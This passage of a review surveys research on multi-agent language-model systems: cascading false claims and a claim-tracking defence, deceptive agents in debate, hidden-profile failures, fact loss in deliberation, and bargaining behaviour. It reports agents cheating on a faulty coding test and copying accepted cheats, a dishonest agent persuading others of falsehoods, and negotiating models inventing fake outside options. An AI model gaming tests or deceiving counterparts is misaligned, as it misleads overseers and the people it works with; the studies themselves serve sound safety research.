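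Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The later agent corrected or weakened a doubtful claim in 54.6% of cases, left it unchanged in 21.3%, and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, it deleted the claim or "overcorrected", distorting or removing something true. Part of the lower error score therefore comes from agents saying less. The chain also had only three agents, and the paper announces tests with five and seven but reports no results from them.

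A difference in the kinds of claims tested might explain why these findings appear to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues. Any of the three models can check a mistake about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but not a notice that a particular company has moved its data. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, cascades are most dangerous for claims about a project, a customer or a recent event, which make up much of the communication between agents at work.

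### Tracking claims as a defence

If agents can't check a claim themselves, the system that carries their messages might do it for them. Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and keeps a record of every claim, who made it and what supports or contradicts it. It handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those that the record lists as confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, and marks the rest as contradictory or uncertain.
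3. Depending on the setting, it checks none of the uncertain claims, only those from influential agents, or all of them.
4. It returns contradictory claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. It forwards claims that remain uncertain with a warning, but does not add them to the confirmed record.

The researchers compared it with three other defences, using planted claims on one chain, one star and one mesh.

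| Defence | Final results without the false claim | Results also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim tracking, no further checks | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracking, influential agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracking, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Screening whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
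| Restricting which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The defences in the last two rows kept out many false claims by stopping the work altogether, so the number of clean results is not enough to judge a defence. Tracking individual claims lets the program send back one bad sentence and keep the rest of the message.

Detecting false claims does little unless the program also blocks them. When Xie and colleagues had the program detect them without blocking them, 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Detection alone also used almost five times as many tokens as no defence.

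The strictest setting costs nearly three times as much as the cheapest and is only 5 points better. The cheapest does well because it catches anything that contradicts the confirmed record, but a false claim about something the record doesn't cover goes through with a warning attached. The checks on uncertain claims relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and few real teams have one that covers their own projects. Performance also varied, and on LangGraph all three settings kept only 77% of results clean when the planted claim was disguised as an urgent security fix.

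### Working out which source lies

A model can judge a claim by checking it directly or by remembering how reliable its source has been. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests whether models track reliability without being told to. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It can't see the routes, so it depends on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The listener gets no hint that any scout might be unreliable.

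The scouts' reports partly overlap, so the listener can detect the liar. Suppose one scout reports that the north road is fast and another that it is slow. At least one is wrong, but the listener can't tell which. If a third scout also says the road is slow, the first is probably the liar, and the listener can discount its later reports about roads that no other scout has seen.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages the reports from all scouts, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the bad scout lied more often, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

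A lone liar is easy to expose when its lies contradict honest reports, but in a debate a dishonest agent can argue back. Most research on debate assumes that all the agents are honest. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and studies an agent that tries to persuade the others of something false. Adding more agents or more rounds did not reliably reduce its influence, and neither did simple defensive prompts. Extra rounds give the dishonest agent more chances to persuade as well as giving honest agents more chances to reply.

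### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can copy each other's behavior as well as each other's claims. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Under the rules, agents had to report the faulty test and could not write code specially to pass it, so passing it meant cheating. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

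Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Among agents whose record contained a cheating program that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat for at least two reasons. The cheat shows them how to pass the test, and the word "accepted" suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these by keeping the cheat the same and adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied a method that they knew had been penalised.

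Permission alone can lead agents to cheat. With no example of cheating in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one sentence explained that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The low cheating rate for agents working alone therefore depends on what they know about how their programs are checked.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. As with claim tracking, spotting something bad does little to stop it from spreading if everyone can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

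Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when they came early. After reading a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In another experiment, where the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid then planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In smaller tests, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When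 a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But GPT-5.6 Terra cheated in 58% of cases after seeing one accepted cheat, up from 17%. All the tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, so cheating may be less common on tasks that can be passed honestly.

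### When the decisive fact stays with one agent

In the cases so far, every agent could see a false claim or a bad example. A group can also go wrong when its members don't share true facts. In a task called a hidden profile, the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option, while facts held by single members reveal the right one. Psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus used such tasks in the 1980s to study how people pool information.

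Suppose that four agents must hire one of two accountants, Osei or Lind, and that every fact carries equal weight. All four agents know three points in Osei's favour: ten years of experience, strong references and a relevant degree. They also all know one point in Lind's favour, fluent Spanish. In addition, each agent knows one good thing about Lind that the others don't:

| | Points for Osei | Points for Lind |
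|---|---|---|
| Facts that all four agents know | 3 | 1 |
| Extra fact that each agent knows alone | 0 | 1 |
| What one agent sees before the discussion | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows in total | 3 | 5 |

Each agent starts out preferring Osei, so a vote before the discussion would be unanimous and wrong. If the agents then talk mainly about the facts they all know, they will hear the same three points for Osei repeatedly and take the agreement as confirmation. To choose Lind, they have to mention the facts that only one of them knows and let those facts change their minds.

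Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks like this about hiring, investing and buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% they would have scored by guessing, as one would expect when the shared facts favor the worse option. The margin of error is at most about 5 points, far too small to explain the gap.

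A single agent that held all the facts scored close to 100%, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it, and the groups failed in how they shared or used it. This comparison doesn't show whether agents never mentioned their private facts or ignored the ones they heard. To fix the first problem, agents would need to ask better questions. To fix the second, they would need to defer less to the majority, which often decides ordinary debates too.

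### Counting the facts that a discussion loses

Even facts that agents mention can disappear later. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with DelibTrace, a method that follows each fact through a discussion. The study used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 disputed questions from news articles.

GPT-5 broke each story into short facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story. It marked a little over half of them as critical, meaning that they could influence the answer to the question. It then divided the facts into four overlapping sets, so that no agent had the whole story. Each agent received one set and a position to argue, yes or no. After every round, GPT-5 checked which facts each agent's message still contained.

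Judging which facts are critical is partly subjective. When people were shown two facts and asked which was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

At the start, agents mentioned almost all of their facts. After three rounds, this share of the critical facts still appeared in at least one agent's message:

| Model | Dilemmas, all read all | Dilemmas, chain | News, all read all | News, chain |
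|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

Across all the tests, groups lost between 21.7% and 72.7% of their critical facts. GPT-4.1 lost the most, possibly because it writes briefly. It used 87 words on average when asked to describe news articles, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

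Wan and colleagues also report that single agents lost 60% to 85% of their own critical facts, but this figure overstates the loss. They compared the facts in an agent's message with the facts it started with, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

This score is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and learns five more from the others scores $5/10 = 0.5$, the same as if it had lost half its facts and learned none. The figures for whole groups don't have this problem, because a group starts with every fact and can't learn more.

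Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their messages about the news without reading anyone else's, the group's retention of critical facts fell by 19.2 points, compared with 67.8 points in a full discussion.

The design of the discussion probably made the loss of facts worse. After the opening round, agents saw only their own and the others' last messages, not their original facts, so any fact that no message repeated was lost for good. Agents were told to keep the facts they knew, but also to write a single paragraph. Giving them their original notes again in each round might prevent much of the loss. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared list of evidence for future systems but did not test one.

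The surviving facts tend to be more general, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 1 (specific) to 5 (abstract), compared with 2.33 for the lost ones. GPT-5 rated the facts that remained after three rounds as seriously misleading to a reader in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. In the dilemma about a trip abroad, for example, a reader might judge a woman harshly for planning to travel without her boyfriend if the account leaves out that she had reminded him several times to renew his passport.

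DelibTrace tracks positions as well as facts. If $p$ is the share of agents that answer yes, the variety of positions is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy of the agents' answers, which measures how divided the group is, is about 0.69 when the group splits evenly between two answers, 0.45 when five of six agents agree and 0 when all do. It fell in every round for GPT-4.1. This isn't clear evidence that the agents persuaded each other, because they were only playing positions that the researchers had assigned. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and network, the final majority matched the answer that the model gave when asked directly, so some agents may have drifted back to the model's own view.

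Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but preserved few additional facts. Mixing models didn't help much either. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories. Single-model groups in which all agents read one another kept an average of 56% across the three models.

Lost facts also make false claims harder to reject. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story based on a news article, and the others true but partial information. Together, the honest agents started with the facts needed to refute the story, but no single agent had them all. GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it could read the whole article. In discussion, however, the false story ended up in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs. Of the groups where it appeared early, only 12.6% were free of it at the end. The 12.6% figure is better evidence that groups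 hold on to false claims than the count of contaminated rounds.

### Why general scepticism cannot fix both failures

A natural response to liars is to make agents more sceptical, especially of a claim that only one agent makes. But the agent with the decisive fact in a hidden profile is also alone. Suppose that a listener believes a lone agent with probability $a$, and that lone agents are wrong in a share $q$ of cases. The listener judges correctly when it rejects a wrong claim or accepts a right one:

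$$q(1 - a) + (1 - q)\,a$$

If lone agents are wrong half the time, this equals 0.5 whatever the value of $a$, because more scepticism causes as many mistakes as it prevents. When $q$ is not one half, the best setting is to believe lone agents always or never, which still gets every exception wrong.

To do better, the listener has to accept right claims more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of right claims and only 20% of wrong ones, it judges correctly 80% of the time for any $q$. Instructions alone are unlikely to achieve this, since prompts that made agents resist wrong peers in debates also made them resist right ones. But better judgement is possible, since Mythos 5 did well with both the lying scout and the hidden profiles, and a general tendency to trust or distrust could not produce both results.

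In one test, a lying scout contradicts other scouts, while in the other, the decisive facts about Lind add to what the group knows without conflicting with any of it. An agent could therefore trust sources less when others have contradicted them, and still ask every agent what it knows that nobody else has mentioned. Anthropic makes a similar comparison with courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents that meet only once have no comparable record of who has been reliable.

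That rule fails against a liar who invents facts that no other agent can check. Until the group has outside evidence, it cannot safely believe or reject such claims. The claim-tracking program instead forwards an uncertain claim with a warning and keeps it out of the confirmed record. Xie and colleagues tested it only against false claims, so nobody yet knows whether agents would give a true but uncertain fact enough weight to choose Lind.

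## Weaknesses in how agents make offers and concessions

An agent in a negotiation, too, can know a decisive fact and fail to use it. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a price and a delivery date. The buyer gains 8 points if it gets its way on price and 2 if it gets its way on delivery. The seller gains 2 for price and 8 for delivery. If they meet in the middle on both issues, each gets $4 + 1 = 5$ points. If the buyer gets its price and the seller gets its delivery date, each gets 8.

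More generally, let $x$ be the buyer's share of the price issue and $y$ its share of the delivery issue. The two sides' points add up to

$$(8x + 2y) + \left(2(1-x) + 8(1-y)\right) = 10 + 6x - 6y$$

The two sides' combined score is 10 points at the midpoint and 16 when the buyer gets its way on price and concedes delivery. A buyer that knows the seller's values can do even better for itself. If the seller would accept the 5 points it gets from an even split, the buyer can ask for everything it wants on price and three-eighths of what it wants on delivery. The buyer then gets 8.75 points and the seller gets 5.

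An agent can miss these gains when it makes its opening offer, reads the other side, makes concessions, or decides whether to accept. Experiments have found failures at each of these steps.

### The opening offer

An anchor is an opening figure that pulls the final terms towards itself. Psychologists have observed this effect in human bargaining, and Bianchi and colleagues reported it for GPT-4 in 2024. In their game, where players divided $100, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 opened about $10 lower than the GPT models of the time and tended to end up with more.

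*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that the first price proposed appeared to strongly anchor the final price in a negotiation with many terms. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, trade-in value, interior and warranty. For each trial, a program drew random weights for how much each side cared about each term. These weights should have affected the price, since a buyer that cares little about price can pay more in return for other things. But in 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly correlated with the first price proposed and only weakly correlated with either side's weights. The researchers did not set the opening prices, so the correlation does not prove that anchoring caused the result.

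A seller can benefit from opening with a high price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 bargain with one another as buyers and sellers 15,000 times. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others. In each round, o3 then gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost, more than any other seller. It won 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides, the highest figures for any seller.

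The second-hand bicycle cost its seller $60. If two sellers both concede at o3's pace, an opening price of $182 falls to $115 and then to $85, while an opening price of $120 falls to $87 and then to $72. After two concessions, the seller who opened higher is still asking $13 more. However, all five models had instructions that recommended aggressive openings, and with so few models it is hard to separate the effect of o3's opening price from that of its other skills.

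Making the first offer gives little advantage by itself. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had each of nine models bargain with a copy of itself over wholesale contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did.

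The content of the first offer matters more. Buyers that made the first offer asked for quantities close to their real demand, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two, which suits neither kind of buyer. In theory, the seller should open with a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept at once and a low-demand buyer will answer with a counteroffer.

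### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps by giving a ranked list of them to one agent, both or neither. They instructed agents with the list to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede them without getting something in return. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each agent's outcome from 0, the point at which it would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

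| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

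These scores appear to leave out failed negotiations. If those count as zero, the Qwen buyer does not gain from facing a seller with the list (0.57 without it, 0.56 with it), while the seller's score falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Whether or not failures are counted, the list did not help the seller.

The agents had understood the list. The researchers used a language model to read each agent's private reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 0.7 on this measure by the middle of the negotiation. In one trial, the buyer began by noting that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three priorities. The measure partly tests reading, because the informed agents' prompt contained the answers. But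 agents without the list also beat chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

Newer models show a similar gap when they bargain over price alone. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on TERMS-Bench, where they bargain with a simulated counterpart that follows fixed rules. The agent cannot see the counterpart's reservation price, urgency or aggressiveness. In one test, the researchers gave agents the best possible estimate of these facts after every round, as exact probabilities. This made up only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall against a near-ideal strategy, and 18% of Grok 4.20's. Without this help, Grok had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but ranked ninth in the share of the surplus it won.

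Telling these two models the hidden facts outright closed the rest of the gap. So strong models can use a known reservation price, which sets exactly how far they can push. They gain much less from probabilities. A ranked list of priorities may be similarly hard to use because it describes what the other side wants but not what it would give up to get it.

Reading a counterpart's messages can make agents bargain worse. TERMS-Bench varies whether the messages give informative or muted hints about the counterpart's real attitude, while keeping its pricing rules the same. All 13 models won less when the hints were informative. The loss ranged from 0.9% of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

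### Concessions that get nothing in return

A good concession comes with a demand. In the two-issue example, the buyer should give way on delivery only if the seller gives way on price. Cosentino and colleagues measured this with two numbers for each new offer. The first is how far the agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted:

$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\ d_f\,\Delta_f)$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the change in the agent's offer on feature $f$, and $d_f$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way the agent believes the other side wants it to go. The other number is how far the agent moved towards its own goals on the $K$ features it cares about most, where $\theta_k$ is its weight on feature $k$:

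$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

When Qwen agents made a concession, $g$ was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

A value near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because $g$ ignores how much each feature matters. If the seller in the two-issue example moves from the midpoint to the ideal trade, it gives up half of the price issue and gains half of the delivery issue. This gives $g = (-0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0$, even though the seller is 3 points better off.

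The contracts give clearer evidence. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior could have asked for more money in return, but the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from cases where the buyer gave way.

Some of this generosity may come from the instructions, which told both agents that reaching a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none. Buyers' generosity also varied by model. Qwen's buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek's were accommodating. With both models, sellers made concessions without getting anything in return.

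Cosentino and colleagues found that making informed agents plan a trade before they spoke did not help them reach more efficient deals. The plan required each agent to name something to concede and something to demand, then combine them in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The researchers measured how far each final deal was from the nearest efficient one, meaning a deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other. For informed agents, the average distance was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it.

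The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20% with the plan. This could be noise, because the failure rates in two runs of the same uninformed condition were 13% and 5%. Giving both sides the list of priorities reduced the distance from an efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053, so information helped the pair, even though it didn't reliably help the agent that held it.

Agents can propose trades that are reasonable on their own but don't respond to the other side's offer. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied that it could include the accessories, but only if the price for the old car went back to $5,000. This reply took back the higher price the buyer had asked for and ignored the down payment it had offered.

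### The pace of concessions

People often hold firm at first, give ground in the middle and then hold firm again. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, all small models that are now well out of date. The task was to agree on the price of a house that the seller would not sell below $225,000 and the buyer would not buy above $235,000. To each side's offers, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

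$$y = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

Here $y$ is the offer at turn $x$. The centre of the curve is $d$, the total movement is $2b$, and $a$ and $c$ set the speed and timing of the concessions. For a negotiation of $T$ turns, they defined rigidity as

$$1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

which is the share of the negotiation that falls outside the burst of fast concessions. With $a = 1$ and six turns, rigidity is 0.78, so the burst takes up about a fifth of the negotiation.

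Human buyers scored 0.64 for rigidity, while model buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39. Scores for human and model sellers were closer, at 0.72 for people and 0.56 to 0.74 for models. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008, but they typically opened at $225,000 and the median deal closed at that price, so the seller made the concessions. This contradicts Shah and colleagues' interpretation of the score as a sign that the buyers were too compliant. The scores may also be quite inaccurate, because they come from fitting a four-parameter curve to negotiations of five or six turns.

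People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, while the models' median deals ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The model buyers usually opened at exactly $225,000, perhaps because the published buyer prompts give that figure as a target.

Having the stronger position also had little effect on the prices the models reached. In further tests, Shah and colleagues gave one side good alternatives and plenty of time. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether that side was the seller or the buyer, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. Some models also deceived the other side by inventing outside options.

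Newer models differ widely in how they concede, but each keeps to one style. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models in TERMS-Bench into five styles, including opening high and holding, opening high and then conceding, and accepting early. No model changed style when its counterpart's behaviour changed. This makes an agent predictable both to its owner and to anyone bargaining against it.

A test that only counted deals would miss what these styles cost. An agent's overall share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its share in completed deals. For two of the models, this gives

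$$\text{Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro: } 0.999 \times 0.523 \approx 0.522$$

$$\text{GLM-5.1: } 0.951 \times 0.721 \approx 0.686$$

Doubao reached more deals than any other model but came twelfth of 13 in surplus, ahead of only GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.189. Doubao also scored lower than a simple rule (0.387) that moves each offer 30% of the remaining distance to the reservation price.

Conceding quickly doesn't always secure more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer gave up 67% of its remaining surplus per round, more than any other buyer. It won the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and had the lowest deal rate (86.4%). It stayed in negotiations for fewer rounds than the other models, which may explain its lower deal rate.

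Liang and Xu compared their agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given what it can infer from the other's offers. The agents got close to the maximum surplus but took much longer.

| | Agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus | 95.4% | 100% |
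| Share after charging for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The researchers penalized delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.7, a deal in the third round keeps $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of its value. Agents exchange offers in seconds, so the discount is better read as a test of what happens if delay sharply reduces profit than as an estimate of real losses. Some of the extra rounds were useful. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and reached 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0%.

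The discount factors also affect bargaining power, because a side that loses little by waiting can hold out for more. When the buyer lost much more from delay than the seller, the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13%, but the agents agreed on 40.2%. When the seller lost more, the buyer's benchmark share was about 91%, but the agents agreed on 70.9%. The agents moved in the right direction but stayed too close to an even split, so the side with the advantage got less than it could have.

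### Accepting bad deals and failing to leave

An agent should at least refuse a deal that loses money. The prompts in the supply-chain study included this instruction, yet one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations with the three weakest models, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Most of these losses came from two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%).

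In 79% of the loss-making contracts, a buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. This mistake is easy to make because average sales are lower than average demand when stock is limited. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to sell at $60 each, and demand follows a bell curve around 40, give or take 10. When demand is low, some units go unsold, and the buyer can't make up for this when demand is high because it has only 40 units. It will sell about 36 units on average and take in $2,160. An agent that simply multiplies 40 by $60 will expect $2,400. If it then agrees to pay $2,300, its expected loss is about $140.

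GPT-4o-mini does much better when the limit is a single number it can compare with a price, such as a budget, than when it must first calculate expected profit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, and the seller also knew the wholesale cost. GPT-4o-mini went over its budget in only 0.36% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine.

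Weaker models sometimes failed even the simple comparison of a price with their budget or cost. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.76% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.91% as a seller. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.25% and 5.75%. Buyers never went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. Most failures came with tight budgets, including some below the seller's cost, where the buyer should have walked away.

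When buyers had generous budgets, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though they had been given that price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget and the seller raised its price to match, an extreme example of the harm that disclosing a value can cause. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not pay above retail.

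Buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that buyers stop haggling once the price is within budget. That is plausible, but part of the gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

Other agents kept bargaining until they reached the limit of 30 rounds without either agreeing to or rejecting the deal, which Zhu and colleagues call a deadlock. Deadlock was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Such an agent loses no money on the purchase, but it wastes computing time and has less time to try any other sellers.

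An agent that keeps to its price limit against most counterparts can still break it against a skilled one. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 products for which no price could suit both sides. As sellers, the five models rarely accepted a loss on these products. GPT-4.1 did so most often, 2.3% of the time on average. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%.

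The most recent models seem to mostly avoid this problem when negotiating simple prices. In TERMS-Bench's impossible cases, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one 0.17% of the time. However, the simulated counterpart is probably less persuasive than o3. For weaker models or complicated contracts, Liang and Xu recommend a separate program that checks the profit before a deal goes through. This check would block losses, but an agent could still accept a small gain when it could have had a large one.

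### Training agents to bargain

Free-form conversation makes it harder to train and test agents because a program cannot easily tell whether a buyer who writes "I was thinking of something nearer $70" is making an offer. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read each conversation to find the latest price and decide whether the agents had agreed, but this can introduce errors.

Bergemann and colleagues kept binding offers separate from talk, as BazaarBench does. Agents use specific commands to make, accept or reject offers, look up past prices, or quit. Every offer is therefore unambiguous, and a program can calculate each side's gain without interpreting any text. This makes the method better for measuring and training agents, but the researchers have not shown that it makes agents bargain better, because they did not compare it with ordinary conversation.

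They used it to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. First, the models learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Then they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each negotiation. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{surplus}}$$

The first two terms reward commands that are well formed and that run. The third rewards consistency, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the agent has already rejected. The last is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

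Imitation made the models much tougher negotiators. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. Against o3-mini, which played no part in the training, it rose from 11.2% to 36.1%. The 8B buyer also improved on the cheapest fifth of items, where there is little surplus to divide. Its share against o3-mini on those items rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, which suggests that the model had learned to scale its offers to an item's value instead of memorising prices.

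For most of the trained agents, though, this toughness meant fewer deals. The 14B seller's deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3% against GPT-4.1 and from 94.5% to 41.0% against o3-mini. Multiplying deal rate by surplus share shows whether an agent gained overall. Imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of all available surplus against GPT-4.1 from about 12% to 28%, because the buyer also closed more deals than before. The 14B seller's share fell from about 38% to at most 34%, even though it won more from each deal it closed.

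The reward stage reversed both effects. The 14B seller again closed 99.0% of deals with GPT-4.1 and 95.5% with o3-mini, but its share of the surplus fell to 40.2% and 37.8%, compared with 39.4% and 33.2% before any training. Most results ended within about 2 points of their starting values.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which pushes agents to close because walking away always earns zero for surplus, while a deal can earn more. The 14B seller did earn more by closing, since 40% of the surplus in nearly every negotiation is more than 68% in half of them. The explanation works less well for the 8B buyer, which the reward stage made worse by the reward's own measure of surplus. After that stage, it won only 20.4% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1, so even if it had closed every negotiation, it would have earned less than the 28% it was getting after imitation.

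The reward also gave the same surplus score, zero, to an agent that sensibly walked away and to one that accepted a loss. After imitation, the 8B seller made loss-making deals in only 0.25% of the impossible cases against o3-mini. After the reward stage it did so in 6.5%, more than the 4% before any training. The 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising losses explicitly and training against a wider range of counterparts, but have not tested either change.

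## How deals change with the information, the model and the instructions

An agent's bargaining results under one set of conditions may not hold under another. When researchers change what the agents know, which model runs them or what their owners tell them, but keep the rest of the negotiation the same, the agents often reach different deals. A change that helps one model can also hurt another.

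### What the two sides know about each other

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the same markets at three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own costs or values. Partial disclosure added a hint, such as confirmation that a profitable price existed. Full disclosure gave every agent everyone's exact costs and values. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own gain. In the main experiments, copies of one model played every role.

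In the bargaining game, a seller with cost $c$ and a buyer with value $v$ took turns to name a price $p$. The researchers scored how evenly each deal divided the surplus:

$$\frac{4(v - p)(p - c)}{(v - c)^2}$$

The bicycle cost its seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. A price of $80 scores $4 \times 20 \times 20 / 40^2 = 1$, the maximum. A price of $95 scores $4 \times 5 \times 35 / 40^2 \approx 0.44$, and failing to reach a deal scores 0.

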